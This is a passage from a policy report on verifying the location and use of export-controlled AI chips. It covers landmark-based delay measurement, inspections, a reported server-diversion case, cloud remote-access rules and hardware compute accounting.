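| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fiber speed |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |

At the speed of light in fiber, the 15 ms reply rules out China only if the chip's connection is no faster than ordinary fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space can be faster, so a smuggler in Hainan with a very direct link might reply in under 18.7 ms. A cautious verifier therefore uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which no equipment can beat. IAPS considers the threat remote, because such links would take great effort to set up and switching between fiber and radio or laser adds delay. It keeps the vacuum speed as a fallback in case the threat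 grows.

A specified requirement would have to state this choice. Otherwise, two exporters with the same 15 ms reading could reach opposite conclusions, both with some justification.

### Why a slow reply proves so little

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains that an owner can always add delay but can never reduce it below the time that light needs. Congestion can also slow a reply, as can indirect routes, which internet companies often use because they suit their commercial arrangements. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is 7,500 km.

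In ping data that IAPS examined, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, while one between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times as far, took 349 ms. Light could travel to the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 km away, and back in 133 ms, so a reply that takes longer than that could have come from anywhere, and neither of these delays gives any information about location.

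Repeating the measurement helps because network problems can only lengthen a round trip. The shortest of several round trips therefore gives the tightest valid limit on the chip's distance. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 15 ms to reply on a busy afternoon and 8 ms at night, the verifier can use the 8 ms. The design document suggests sending about 20 pings in a row, and running further rounds over hours or days before anyone treats a chip as suspicious.

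Even so, checks may often fail to confirm the location of chips that are where they should be. When IAPS applied the vacuum speed of light to real ping times, its rough impression was that checks on nearby chips might be inconclusive more than half the time. Better-placed landmarks should reduce that figure, but a rule must still specify what happens after an inconclusive result. If each one counted as an alarm, even a method with a tenth as many inconclusive results would exceed the limit of one false alarm in 1,000 checks in the performance-based draft given earlier. If inconclusive results had no consequences, a smuggler could avoid detection by delaying the replies.

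IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real measurements give a round trip of 9.33 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka at the fiber speed. If the chip were in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48.5 ms, and the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. IAPS correctly concludes that the first reply rules out China and the second does not, but the first does so only narrowly, because the closest Chinese territory, near the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km from Osaka. At the vacuum speed, the first limit grows to about 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, so a legal chip in Tokyo would fail the test.

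### Where to put the landmark servers

A landmark in Tokyo would solve that problem. A chip in the same city might reply in 1 or 2 ms, which would put it within 150 or 300 km even on the cautious assumption. In general, the longest acceptable round trip is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory, divided by 150 km per millisecond. For a landmark in Taipei, roughly 170 km from the Chinese mainland, that is about 1.1 ms. A landmark in Seoul would need an even shorter limit because the North Korean border is only about 40 km away, though IAPS notes that North Korea's poor connections make a very fast reply from there unlikely.

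The number of landmarks needed therefore depends on geography. IAPS thinks a few each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. In East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each landmark might cover only one large city or subregion. IAPS estimates that several dozen worldwide would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) gives a figure of just under 500, but for the harder task of locating chips accurately everywhere.

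Delay depends on the network connection as well as the distance. The design document recommends data centers that link directly to chip owners' internet providers, because a private network in between can add delay. In countries with less developed networks, providers may route even domestic traffic abroad. A landmark near the chip can then appear to be in another country, and an exporter can do little to fix the routing.

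Each landmark defines a circle that must contain the chip, so with several landmarks the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Some systems also estimate the most likely position from the usual relationship between delay and distance on the local network. The design document proposes converting delay to distance with a curve that about 95 percent of known distances fall below. This gives smaller circles than a limit based on the speed of light, but about one measurement in 20 would place a machine closer to the landmark than it really is. Such an estimate can help investigators decide where to look first, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the chip is outside China.

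Neither approach can identify the chip's address. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the 1,200 km circle rules out China but includes Singapore, Ho Chi Minh City, Bangkok and Jakarta. If a reseller moved the chip from its licensed building to a warehouse in Bangkok, an 8 ms reply would be consistent with both places. A much faster reply would rule out Bangkok, but the chip could still have gone to another company in the same city as the licensed building.

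### What tests have shown

A basic version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, the chip at the center of many smuggling reports. Public accounts of this prototype give few details. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" and do not say who built it or how accurate it was. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the prototype's landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running programs on Google's computers. A government could therefore probably rent landmarks instead of building them. But the prototype does not show how often thousands of chips, behind many different firewalls, would answer quickly enough.

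*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). It cites H100 prototypes as evidence that the method is feasible but does not report that any of them achieved that accuracy.

Alpay and Alpay's experiments on rented chips provide better numbers. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, 30 of 48 landmarks got a reply, and the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of 11 decoy cities, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik. The researchers then used a larger public network of probes, RIPE Atlas, to locate a machine containing a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Across the world, 169 probes got a reply. The researchers discarded one because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered location, which was apparently wrong. The other 168 placed the machine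 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoys. For an older V100 chip, whose nearest reliable probe was farther away, the distance was 270 km.

These results show how much the precision of a location estimate depends on nearby landmarks. The B200's closest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which Alpay and Alpay convert to 79 km at the fiber speed. The vacuum speed would give nearly 120 km, still precise enough for most countries. But the replies in the B200 test came from a network port on the host machine, not from the chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately, by its internal timing patterns, and combined both sets of evidence in one certificate. The experiment therefore tests the landmarks well, but not how quickly a chip can sign a reply.

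Other research on ordinary cloud computers suggests similar accuracy. *GeoFINDR* (2025) reports errors as low as 22.1 km, even when the cloud provider lies about the location. The design document cites European research that achieved accuracy within 100 km using 80 landmarks. Both figures come from places with many landmarks, and accuracy may be lower in Malaysia or Thailand.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

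Nvidia already offers software that contains much of what a location check would need. In December 2025 it announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of its chips. At about the same time, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in and had shown it privately to customers. According to TechInformed's account of that report, the software would combine data from the chip with the time the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder reported that the software would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, and that Nvidia expected to offer it first on Blackwell chips.

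Nvidia released the service for free in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers that reports power use, temperature, performance, errors and software settings. They can view their chips worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. The launch announcement doesn't describe using signal delay to check location, so a zone appears to reflect what the customer entered, not what Nvidia measured.

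Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on the last two, with checks every day or on demand. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the service does not verify the identity of the chips in many known smuggling cases. This is a limit of the service, since the H100 has its own key and can attest through Nvidia's other software.

Nvidia presents the service as a tool for keeping data centers running well. In its December announcement, the company does not mention smuggling and says its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which Transformer judged to be wrong. But according to Mulligan, Nvidia has acknowledged that software to report a chip's location would be technically feasible.

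The main weakness of Fleet Intelligence for export control is that customers can choose not to install it, as TechSpot pointed out before the service's release. A law-abiding cloud company might use it to show regulators that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it. A rule that required delay-based checks would have to make an equivalent program mandatory.

### Why not GPS?

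GPS would be far more precise. IAPS puts its usual error at 3 to 100 meters, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But GPS signals are weak and often fail to get through data center walls. AI chips also have no GPS receiver, and IAPS doubts they have room for the extra parts needed to make one resistant to fake signals.

The larger problem with GPS is that its ordinary signals carry no proof of where they came from. A receiver calculates its position from the signals it picks up, so an owner could broadcast false ones inside the building and make a chip in Shanghai report that it was in Kuala Lumpur. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment for this kind of deception for about $200. In another demonstration, a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Delay-based verification avoids this weakness because the clock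 is in the landmark server, outside the owner's control. Looking up a chip's internet address is no safer than GPS, since the owner can route the chip's traffic through another country.

Newer satellite signals may supplement delay measurements. Europe's Galileo system can authenticate its civilian signals, and the design document suggests using them near borders, where delays are too imprecise. The data center would need an antenna with a clear view of the sky. The signals would establish only the antenna's position, so the verifier would still need to show that the chips were close to it.

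### Chips that cannot answer

Delay-based verification works only when a chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that it reveals little about chips between export and installation, when they are in boxes, trucks and warehouses. Much smuggling happens at that stage. If the servers in the Super Micro case never ran in Southeast Asia before they allegedly went on to China, landmarks there would have received no replies, and the missing replies would have been the only sign of trouble.

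A rule could set a date by which every exported chip must give its first acceptable reply, and require the exporter to explain any chip that misses it. The deadline would have to allow for legitimate delays, because chips may sit in storage for months while a data center is built, and some buyers keep spares. A smuggler would have the same period to move and sell the chips. Under the design document, owners of running chips would report events such as resale and retirement, so that a chip that stops replying for a good reason is not mistaken for a stolen one.

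Honest owners also have to cooperate. Most data centers use firewalls that block unexpected messages from outside, so their operators would need to let the landmark traffic through. Some secure data centers are "air-gapped", meaning they have no internet connection. Trade associations cite these sites in objecting to the Chip Security Act, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that they could use audits or company attestations instead. That works under a menu rule, or under a specified requirement with an exception, but the exception would also attract owners who don't want their chips to respond to location checks.

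## How else can a chip's location be checked?

The alternatives to delay-based verification rely on records, on people or cameras at the site, or on having the owner send in a chip. Avellar and Grunewald assess five such methods and think each could be running within about a year. BIS or an independent auditor could carry out any of them, though BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. The Chip Security Act adds company attestation, which Avellar and Grunewald do not rate as a location method.

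| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return of chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
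| Delay-based verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Company attestation | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

An "established" method is already used for export controls or for another kind of verification. A "relatively established" method would need some changes before it could be used. Nobody yet uses a "novel" method to enforce export controls. A method's intrusiveness depends on how much access the checker needs to a company's buildings, systems and private information.

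Avellar and Grunewald rated each method's effectiveness by considering three kinds of adversary: well-funded organizations linked to a state, commercial buyers hiding behind shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips to forbidden customers. A method rates "high" if all three would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated adversary could get around it, and "low" if it would fail against one adversary with moderate resources.

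These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not field measurements. A rating of "high" doesn't correspond to a specific detection probability, so an exporter could not cite the table to show that a method detects, say, 95 percent of diversions. The rating for random returns is especially tentative because no export control agency has tried them.

### Tracing documents

An auditor, BIS or the exporter's compliance staff picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through the paperwork. They first compare the export license with the invoice, the purchase order, the customer's statement of intended use and the electronic filing the exporter made before shipment. The parties, quantities and destinations should match. They then check the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving records to see whether the goods traveled as declared. The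 result is a list of discrepancies to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

The main weakness is that a smuggler can forge documents or hide behind an obscure corporate structure. Even genuine shipping records show only that a chip arrived, not that it stayed. In the Super Micro case, the buyer in Southeast Asia allegedly took delivery, so the records up to that point could have been accurate.

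Chips are hard to trace through foreign resellers, so Avellar and Grunewald see a narrower use for this method in confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

### Sending an inspector

Before an on-site inspection, the company submits its license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors. At the site, inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample, and compare them with the company's records and its reports to BIS. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report that lists any discrepancies. BIS could use that report when deciding whether to renew a license.

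BIS's filings do not show which chips should be in a given building, but a visit can still be useful. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and its only building has room for 2,000, inspectors have good reason to ask where the rest are.

An inspection also shows only where the chips are on one day. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by the location-technology company GeoComply and the advocacy group American Security Fund, cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips from data centers outside China. According to the report, the chips passed inspection there, and someone then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. This account is secondhand, but better inspections would not fix the weakness it describes, because the chips were real and in the right place when the inspectors came.

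### How staged servers allegedly fooled inspectors

The Super Micro indictment describes a simpler deception, in which the real servers had already left. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). As orders from the Southeast Asian buyer grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, defendants Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly took steps to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped the buyer's executives control access during audits, and helped produce false leases. The leases suggested that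 the buyer had enough data center space for all the servers it was ordering.

Prosecutors say that during one inspection, a Super Micro auditor who should have been at the site was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for (The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*).

For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with nonworking replica servers. The Department of Justice says they staged thousands of these during the scheme. Some of the August replicas were reused when the Commerce Department came to check on the shipments in December 2025. Before that visit, the third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers to them and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing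 this.

During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, but AsiaOne's report on the plea still cites the indictment for the claim about the staging. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, and Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

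Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone they meet against the names the company submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, followed by cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on. A smuggler can move a sticker to a replica with a hair dryer, but the replica lacks the private key needed to sign a reply.

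This last check would probably have exposed the replicas. Inspectors could have chosen a few boxes at random, had the servers connected to power and checked whether the chips inside could sign a new random number. This takes longer than reading stickers and requires suitable power and cabling. An ordinary warehouse may lack these, but inspectors could take a few servers to a working data center nearby.

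Rehman recommends random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors already make. Such visits might not have been enough here, because the replicas allegedly used in August were still available in December, and inspectors who only counted boxes might not have detected them.

The "high" rating for on-site inspection therefore seems to apply only to thorough inspections. A visit that a few people can defeat with replicas and a hair dryer would rate lower under Avellar and Grunewald's definitions. A menu rule that accepts "an on-site inspection" would have to specify what inspectors must do, or exporters could comply by having someone count boxes.

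### Watching by video

An auditor can check a site by video instead of traveling to it. In a remote video inspection, fixed cameras show the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers, while staff share screens from the systems that manage the equipment. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions. Walkthroughs suit sites where nobody can install permanent cameras. In both cases, the auditor compares the footage with the inventory and writes a report, as they would after a physical visit.

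Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor stands for testing missile engines.

Realistic AI-generated video is now a serious threat to this method, because a company could replace the live feed with a synthetic one that shows a full data center. Avellar and Grunewald propose several defenses:

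- Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor can tell that the footage comes from that device.
- Each fixed camera stands in view of another, so that anyone tampering with it appears on film.
- The auditor makes unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.
- Laser scanners track movement around the equipment, so a cheat has to deceive more than the cameras.

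Suitable cameras may be hard to find. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial model they found records its location or the time.

If an employee holds up the right code, the video is probably live, but the employee could be in a different building. Location data from the camera would help only if the company could not fake it, and ordinary GPS data can be faked. Replicas are also hard to detect by video because the auditor cannot pick up a server or examine the edge of a sticker. The auditor can ask an employee to do so, but that employee may be helping to deceive the auditor.

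### Calling chips back at random

Under a random return scheme, BIS or an auditor picks chips by serial number from a registry and orders the owners to send those chips in. An owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip against export records and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or an on-site inspection.

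The deadline is short because an owner with more time could retrieve the chip from China. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorized place. Two days is still long enough to fly a chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler would first have to get hold of it. A broker who has sold 500 servers to several Chinese buyers would have to locate one particular chip, persuade its new owner to take a server apart, and get the chip through customs. A company that keeps diverted chips in its own data center in Shenzhen would have an easier time, so the method probably works better against brokers than against well-organized users.

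Avellar and Grunewald argue that removing a few chips is only a small burden, because data centers already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. That is roughly five chips a year, so technicians there already know how to remove one. To limit disruption further, BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock.

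Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to these existing replacements, but this depends on how many chips BIS requests. In a fleet of a thousand chips, one request a year would increase removals by about a fifth, and five would roughly double them. Five more removals are still few for a fleet of that size, and they make diversion much easier to detect. If half the fleet had gone to China and the smuggler could not bring chips back in time, one request would have a 50 percent chance of exposing the diversion, and five would have about a 97 percent chance.

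The method needs a registry of chip serial numbers and owners, such as the optional record in the Chip Security Act. Embassies and commercial offices would also need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Staff would have to check for replicas and for real chips carrying another chip's serial number. An owner who had sold a thousand H100s to China could keep ten and relabel one whenever a request arrived. The office could detect this by installing the returned chip in a test server and checking its cryptographic identity, though that would take more equipment and skill than reading a label.

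### Taking the company's word

In a company attestation, the company that runs the chips reports their location based on its own inventory, purchase records, repair logs and disposal records. BIS receives the statement but may not see the evidence behind it.

BIS already requires something similar under a 2024 program that lets approved data centers receive controlled chips with less licensing. Operators must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 would accept periodic attestations more widely, subject to the conditions on control, repair and disposal described earlier.

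Attestation works best for the companies that are least likely to divert chips. A large American cloud company has a lot to lose by lying, since it has assets the government can reach and a business that depends on buying more chips. A shell company set up to smuggle a few shipments has neither, so it would sign any attestation BIS requested.

An honest company can also make a false statement if its employees deceive it. Super Micro says its employees deceived it. Its compliance staff held suspicious shipments, but its co-founder allegedly worked to get them released. Super Micro could not have attested to those servers under the amendment, because it had sold them and no longer controlled them. But an executive at a cloud company could mislead its compliance staff in a similar way. Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring companies to let an outside auditor test a sample of the inventory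 behind each attestation.

### Sites with no outside connection

Chips in an air-gapped data center cannot answer a landmark server, and the site cannot send live video unless the operator allows a separate connection for the cameras. The operator of a secret or sensitive site is also unlikely to want its server room on video. The company can still provide documents and attestations, but both depend on what it chooses to disclose. To get independent evidence, someone has to visit the site or have a chip sent out.

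At an air-gapped site, an inspector could still connect a trusted device to a chip by cable and have the chip sign a random number with its private key. The inspector would not need to time the reply because they would already know where the building is. Some operators would refuse to connect an outside device, and some might not let a chip leave after it had processed secret data. An exemption for air-gapped sites would therefore need to name the physical check that replaces the signal, and the operator would have to agree to that check before the chips were shipped.

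### Using one check to trigger another

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining these methods in layers. Delay-based checks would run all the time, remote video would provide regular confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and those where something looked wrong. For a shipment to Malaysia, the sequence might be:

1. The buyer's receiving records show that 800 chips have arrived, and each chip has 60 days to give an acceptable reply to a landmark server.
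2. After 60 days, 300 chips have not replied, and the buyer says they are in storage.
3. An auditor directs a video walkthrough of the warehouse and asks staff to open several boxes.
4. If the explanation still looks doubtful, inspectors arrive at short notice, switch on a random sample of servers and check the chips' identities.

This sequence reserves the most expensive step for the cases that need it. It also makes inconclusive signals easier to tolerate, because a slow reply leads to a video call before anyone accuses the owner of smuggling. The checks can also reinforce one another. During a video walkthrough, an auditor could have staff switch off one server and see whether its chips stop responding to the landmark, which would link the server on screen to the chips on the network.

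A check made only after an alarm can show whether the alarm was real, but it cannot find diversions that raised no alarm. To find those, BIS would have to inspect some sites at random, including sites whose chips appear to be in order. Suppose delay-based checks detect 60 percent of diversions and random inspections independently detect half. Together they would detect 80 percent, because the inspections would find half of the 40 percent that the delay-based checks missed.

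That calculation fails if the same deception defeats both checks. Document reviews, inspections and video all involve comparing findings with an inventory that the company usually supplies. If the company leaves 200 chips off the list, all three may miss them. A registry built from the chip maker's sales records would make this deception harder.

The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country when deciding what to inspect. For chips, BIS could similarly compare a buyer's purchases with the electricity its buildings use, the space it actually leases and the servers that Chinese resellers advertise.

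## Can the use of a chip be verified, and not only its location?

A chip can stay in its licensed building in Kuala Lumpur while a company in Shenzhen uses it all year to train a model. None of the location checks described so far would detect this. The chip's lawful owner could also use it for something the license forbids, such as weapons design. Officials can verify use to some extent today, but mostly by examining customers and billing records. Methods for examining the computation itself still exist mostly as designs.

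### Renting chips through the cloud

For years, renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. BIS took that position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by Wiley, an American law firm. A data center could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

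The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this freedom when it took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who sends covered chips to a data center now needs a license if they know that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

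The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Restricted companies can still rent less than that without triggering the new requirement.

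The rule also requires an operator to get a license if its data center starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after its chips arrive. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

A chip's location reveals almost nothing about compliance with this rule. The operator has to know who owns its customers, how much capacity they get, and sometimes what they are running, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s without this license to recommend products, but not to train a general language model, even though the building, customer and invoice could be the same in both cases.

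A chip in China may be there legally. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). For a chip exported under such a license, who uses it and for what purpose matters more than where it is.

### Checking customers before a sale

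Avellar and Grunewald assess four methods for checking users and uses, on the same scales as their location methods:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
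| Compute provisioning audits | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

These ratings are again judgments rather than test results. None of the four is rated "high", which by the researchers' definitions means that a sophisticated adversary could get around any of them.

Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. An enhanced check goes further:

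1. The exporter collects the names of the buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), directors, executives and major shareholders. It also asks what the chips are for and where they will be.
2. The exporter screens these names against government lists, such as BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Commercial platforms can search corporate filings for links that the buyer did not disclose.
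3. The exporter sends BIS a form stating that it verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

A platform with old or incomplete records may miss a well-hidden owner. The check also happens before the sale, so it would not show whether the buyer later got new owners or customers.

Choosing which buyers to check may matter more. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve enhanced checks for high-risk cases, which exporters would identify by red flags. But Nvidia's lawyer told Congress that the company's ordinary review of Megaspeed found no red flags, so an enhanced check might never have begun. A trigger based on the number of chips ordered would be harder to overlook. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring chip exporters and data centers to examine their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

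An audit establishes whether the exporter really did its checks. It also looks for "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the chips. The audit would work as follows:

1. For each customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months, the exporter uploads a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform.
2. BIS software compares these reports with export licenses and shipping records, and flags any large customer without a report.
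3. BIS officers review the high-risk cases and decide whether to act.

The second step matters because an exporter could avoid scrutiny by leaving a customer out. It would not catch ten shell companies each buying slightly less than the threshold, unless the software also connected their owners. BIS would have to build this system first. Even a perfect audit would show only that the exporter asked the right questions, and the customer may still have lied.

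### Comparing declared use with the customer's business

In this method, the customer declares its line of business, the work it plans to run and the regions where that work will run. An accredited auditor compares the declaration with business registry filings, annual reports and financial statements, then reports the result to BIS. A biology laboratory's request for far more computing power than its research seems to need would be a red flag.

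Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "low" because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business explains the order. The method is especially weak for cloud companies, because almost any order is consistent with a business that rents out computing power. Avellar and Grunewald recommend it for countries where the risk of diversion is low, or as one check among several.

To limit the burden, exporters could apply it only to customers above a certain size. But Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power, so a size threshold could miss them.

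### Auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply

Compute provisioning audits measure how much computing each customer receives. Avellar and Grunewald described them in preparation for limits that BIS might set. The November rule makes such audits useful now.

1. The cloud provider compiles each customer's billing records and the logs of which chips it used.
2. The provider calculates the work done, using the formula below.
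3. The provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, the provider reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor.

> operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, the customer performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the provider knows only that utilization was between 20 and 60 percent, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The peak speed also roughly doubles for 8-bit numbers, so a rule would have to specify how to count 8-bit operations.

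The November rule avoids these problems by limiting capacity. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP whether busy or idle, so an auditor only needs to count the chips available to restricted companies.

A company could get around a capacity limit by renting from several providers. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, which share resources and work as a unified whole, but data centers owned by separate companies might not count as linked. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Performing that many in 90 days at 40 percent utilization would take about 32,000 H100s, or more than 40 separate rentals just under the capacity limit. Using those rentals together in one training run would be slow with ordinary methods, and connecting the data centers might make them "linked". Splitting is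 much easier for a company that needs only two or three times the limit.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. US law may prevent this. Lawmakers say it bars cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Their bill, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, said it would require providers to verify users' identities, but the provisions that IANS describes are voluntary.

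This kind of audit shows how much computing a customer bought and when, but not the customer's data or models, so it cannot distinguish a recommender system from a language model.

### Measuring the work on the chip

Some researchers propose using the chip itself to produce the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods, based on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

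**Compute accounting** measures the size of a job or the number of hours a chip has been active. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the reading with its private key, as it does in cryptographic attestation. A cloud provider could not alter the reading without invalidating the signature. The reading reveals nothing about the customer's data beyond how much work the chip did.

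A report can be misleading even if every reading in it is genuine. If a customer used 1,000 chips and the provider submitted readings from only 500, every signature would be valid. The verifier therefore needs to know which chips were working together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss building chips into fixed groups whose members can communicate quickly only with one another, or having each chip check the identity of the chips it connects to. Both approaches would need protection against tampering and a way for operators to replace broken chips.

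**Workload classification** means inferring what kind of work chips are doing from outward signs. Training a very large model, for example, uses many chips at a steady high rate, and the chips exchange data in characteristic patterns. A classifier could look for these signs without reading the data. The verifier would still learn roughly what a customer was doing, which some companies would consider confidential. Customers could also disguise a job by adding meaningless computation or by dividing the job among several data centers.

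**Detailed workload verification** would prove a specific fact, such as that a customer did not train on a particular dataset. The job would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing the work. The customer's data would stay private, and only the signed result would leave the environment.

Parts of this technology exist. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, which allows confidential work on a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that confidential work across many chips would probably also need encryption on the fast links between them, which Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips provide. But encryption does not classify the data it protects, and if it hides a customer's work from the cloud provider, the provider may find it harder to notice a prohibited use.

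Substantial research problems remain. O'Gara and colleagues ask which measurements would classify work accurately without slowing it down, and how to keep those measurements accurate when a customer is trying to deceive the verifier. They also don't know how to verify a dataset reliably when each chip in a large job handles only part of it. Signed compute accounting looks closest to practical use because it needs a trustworthy counter and does not have to interpret the work.

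### Secure processors that check agreed rules

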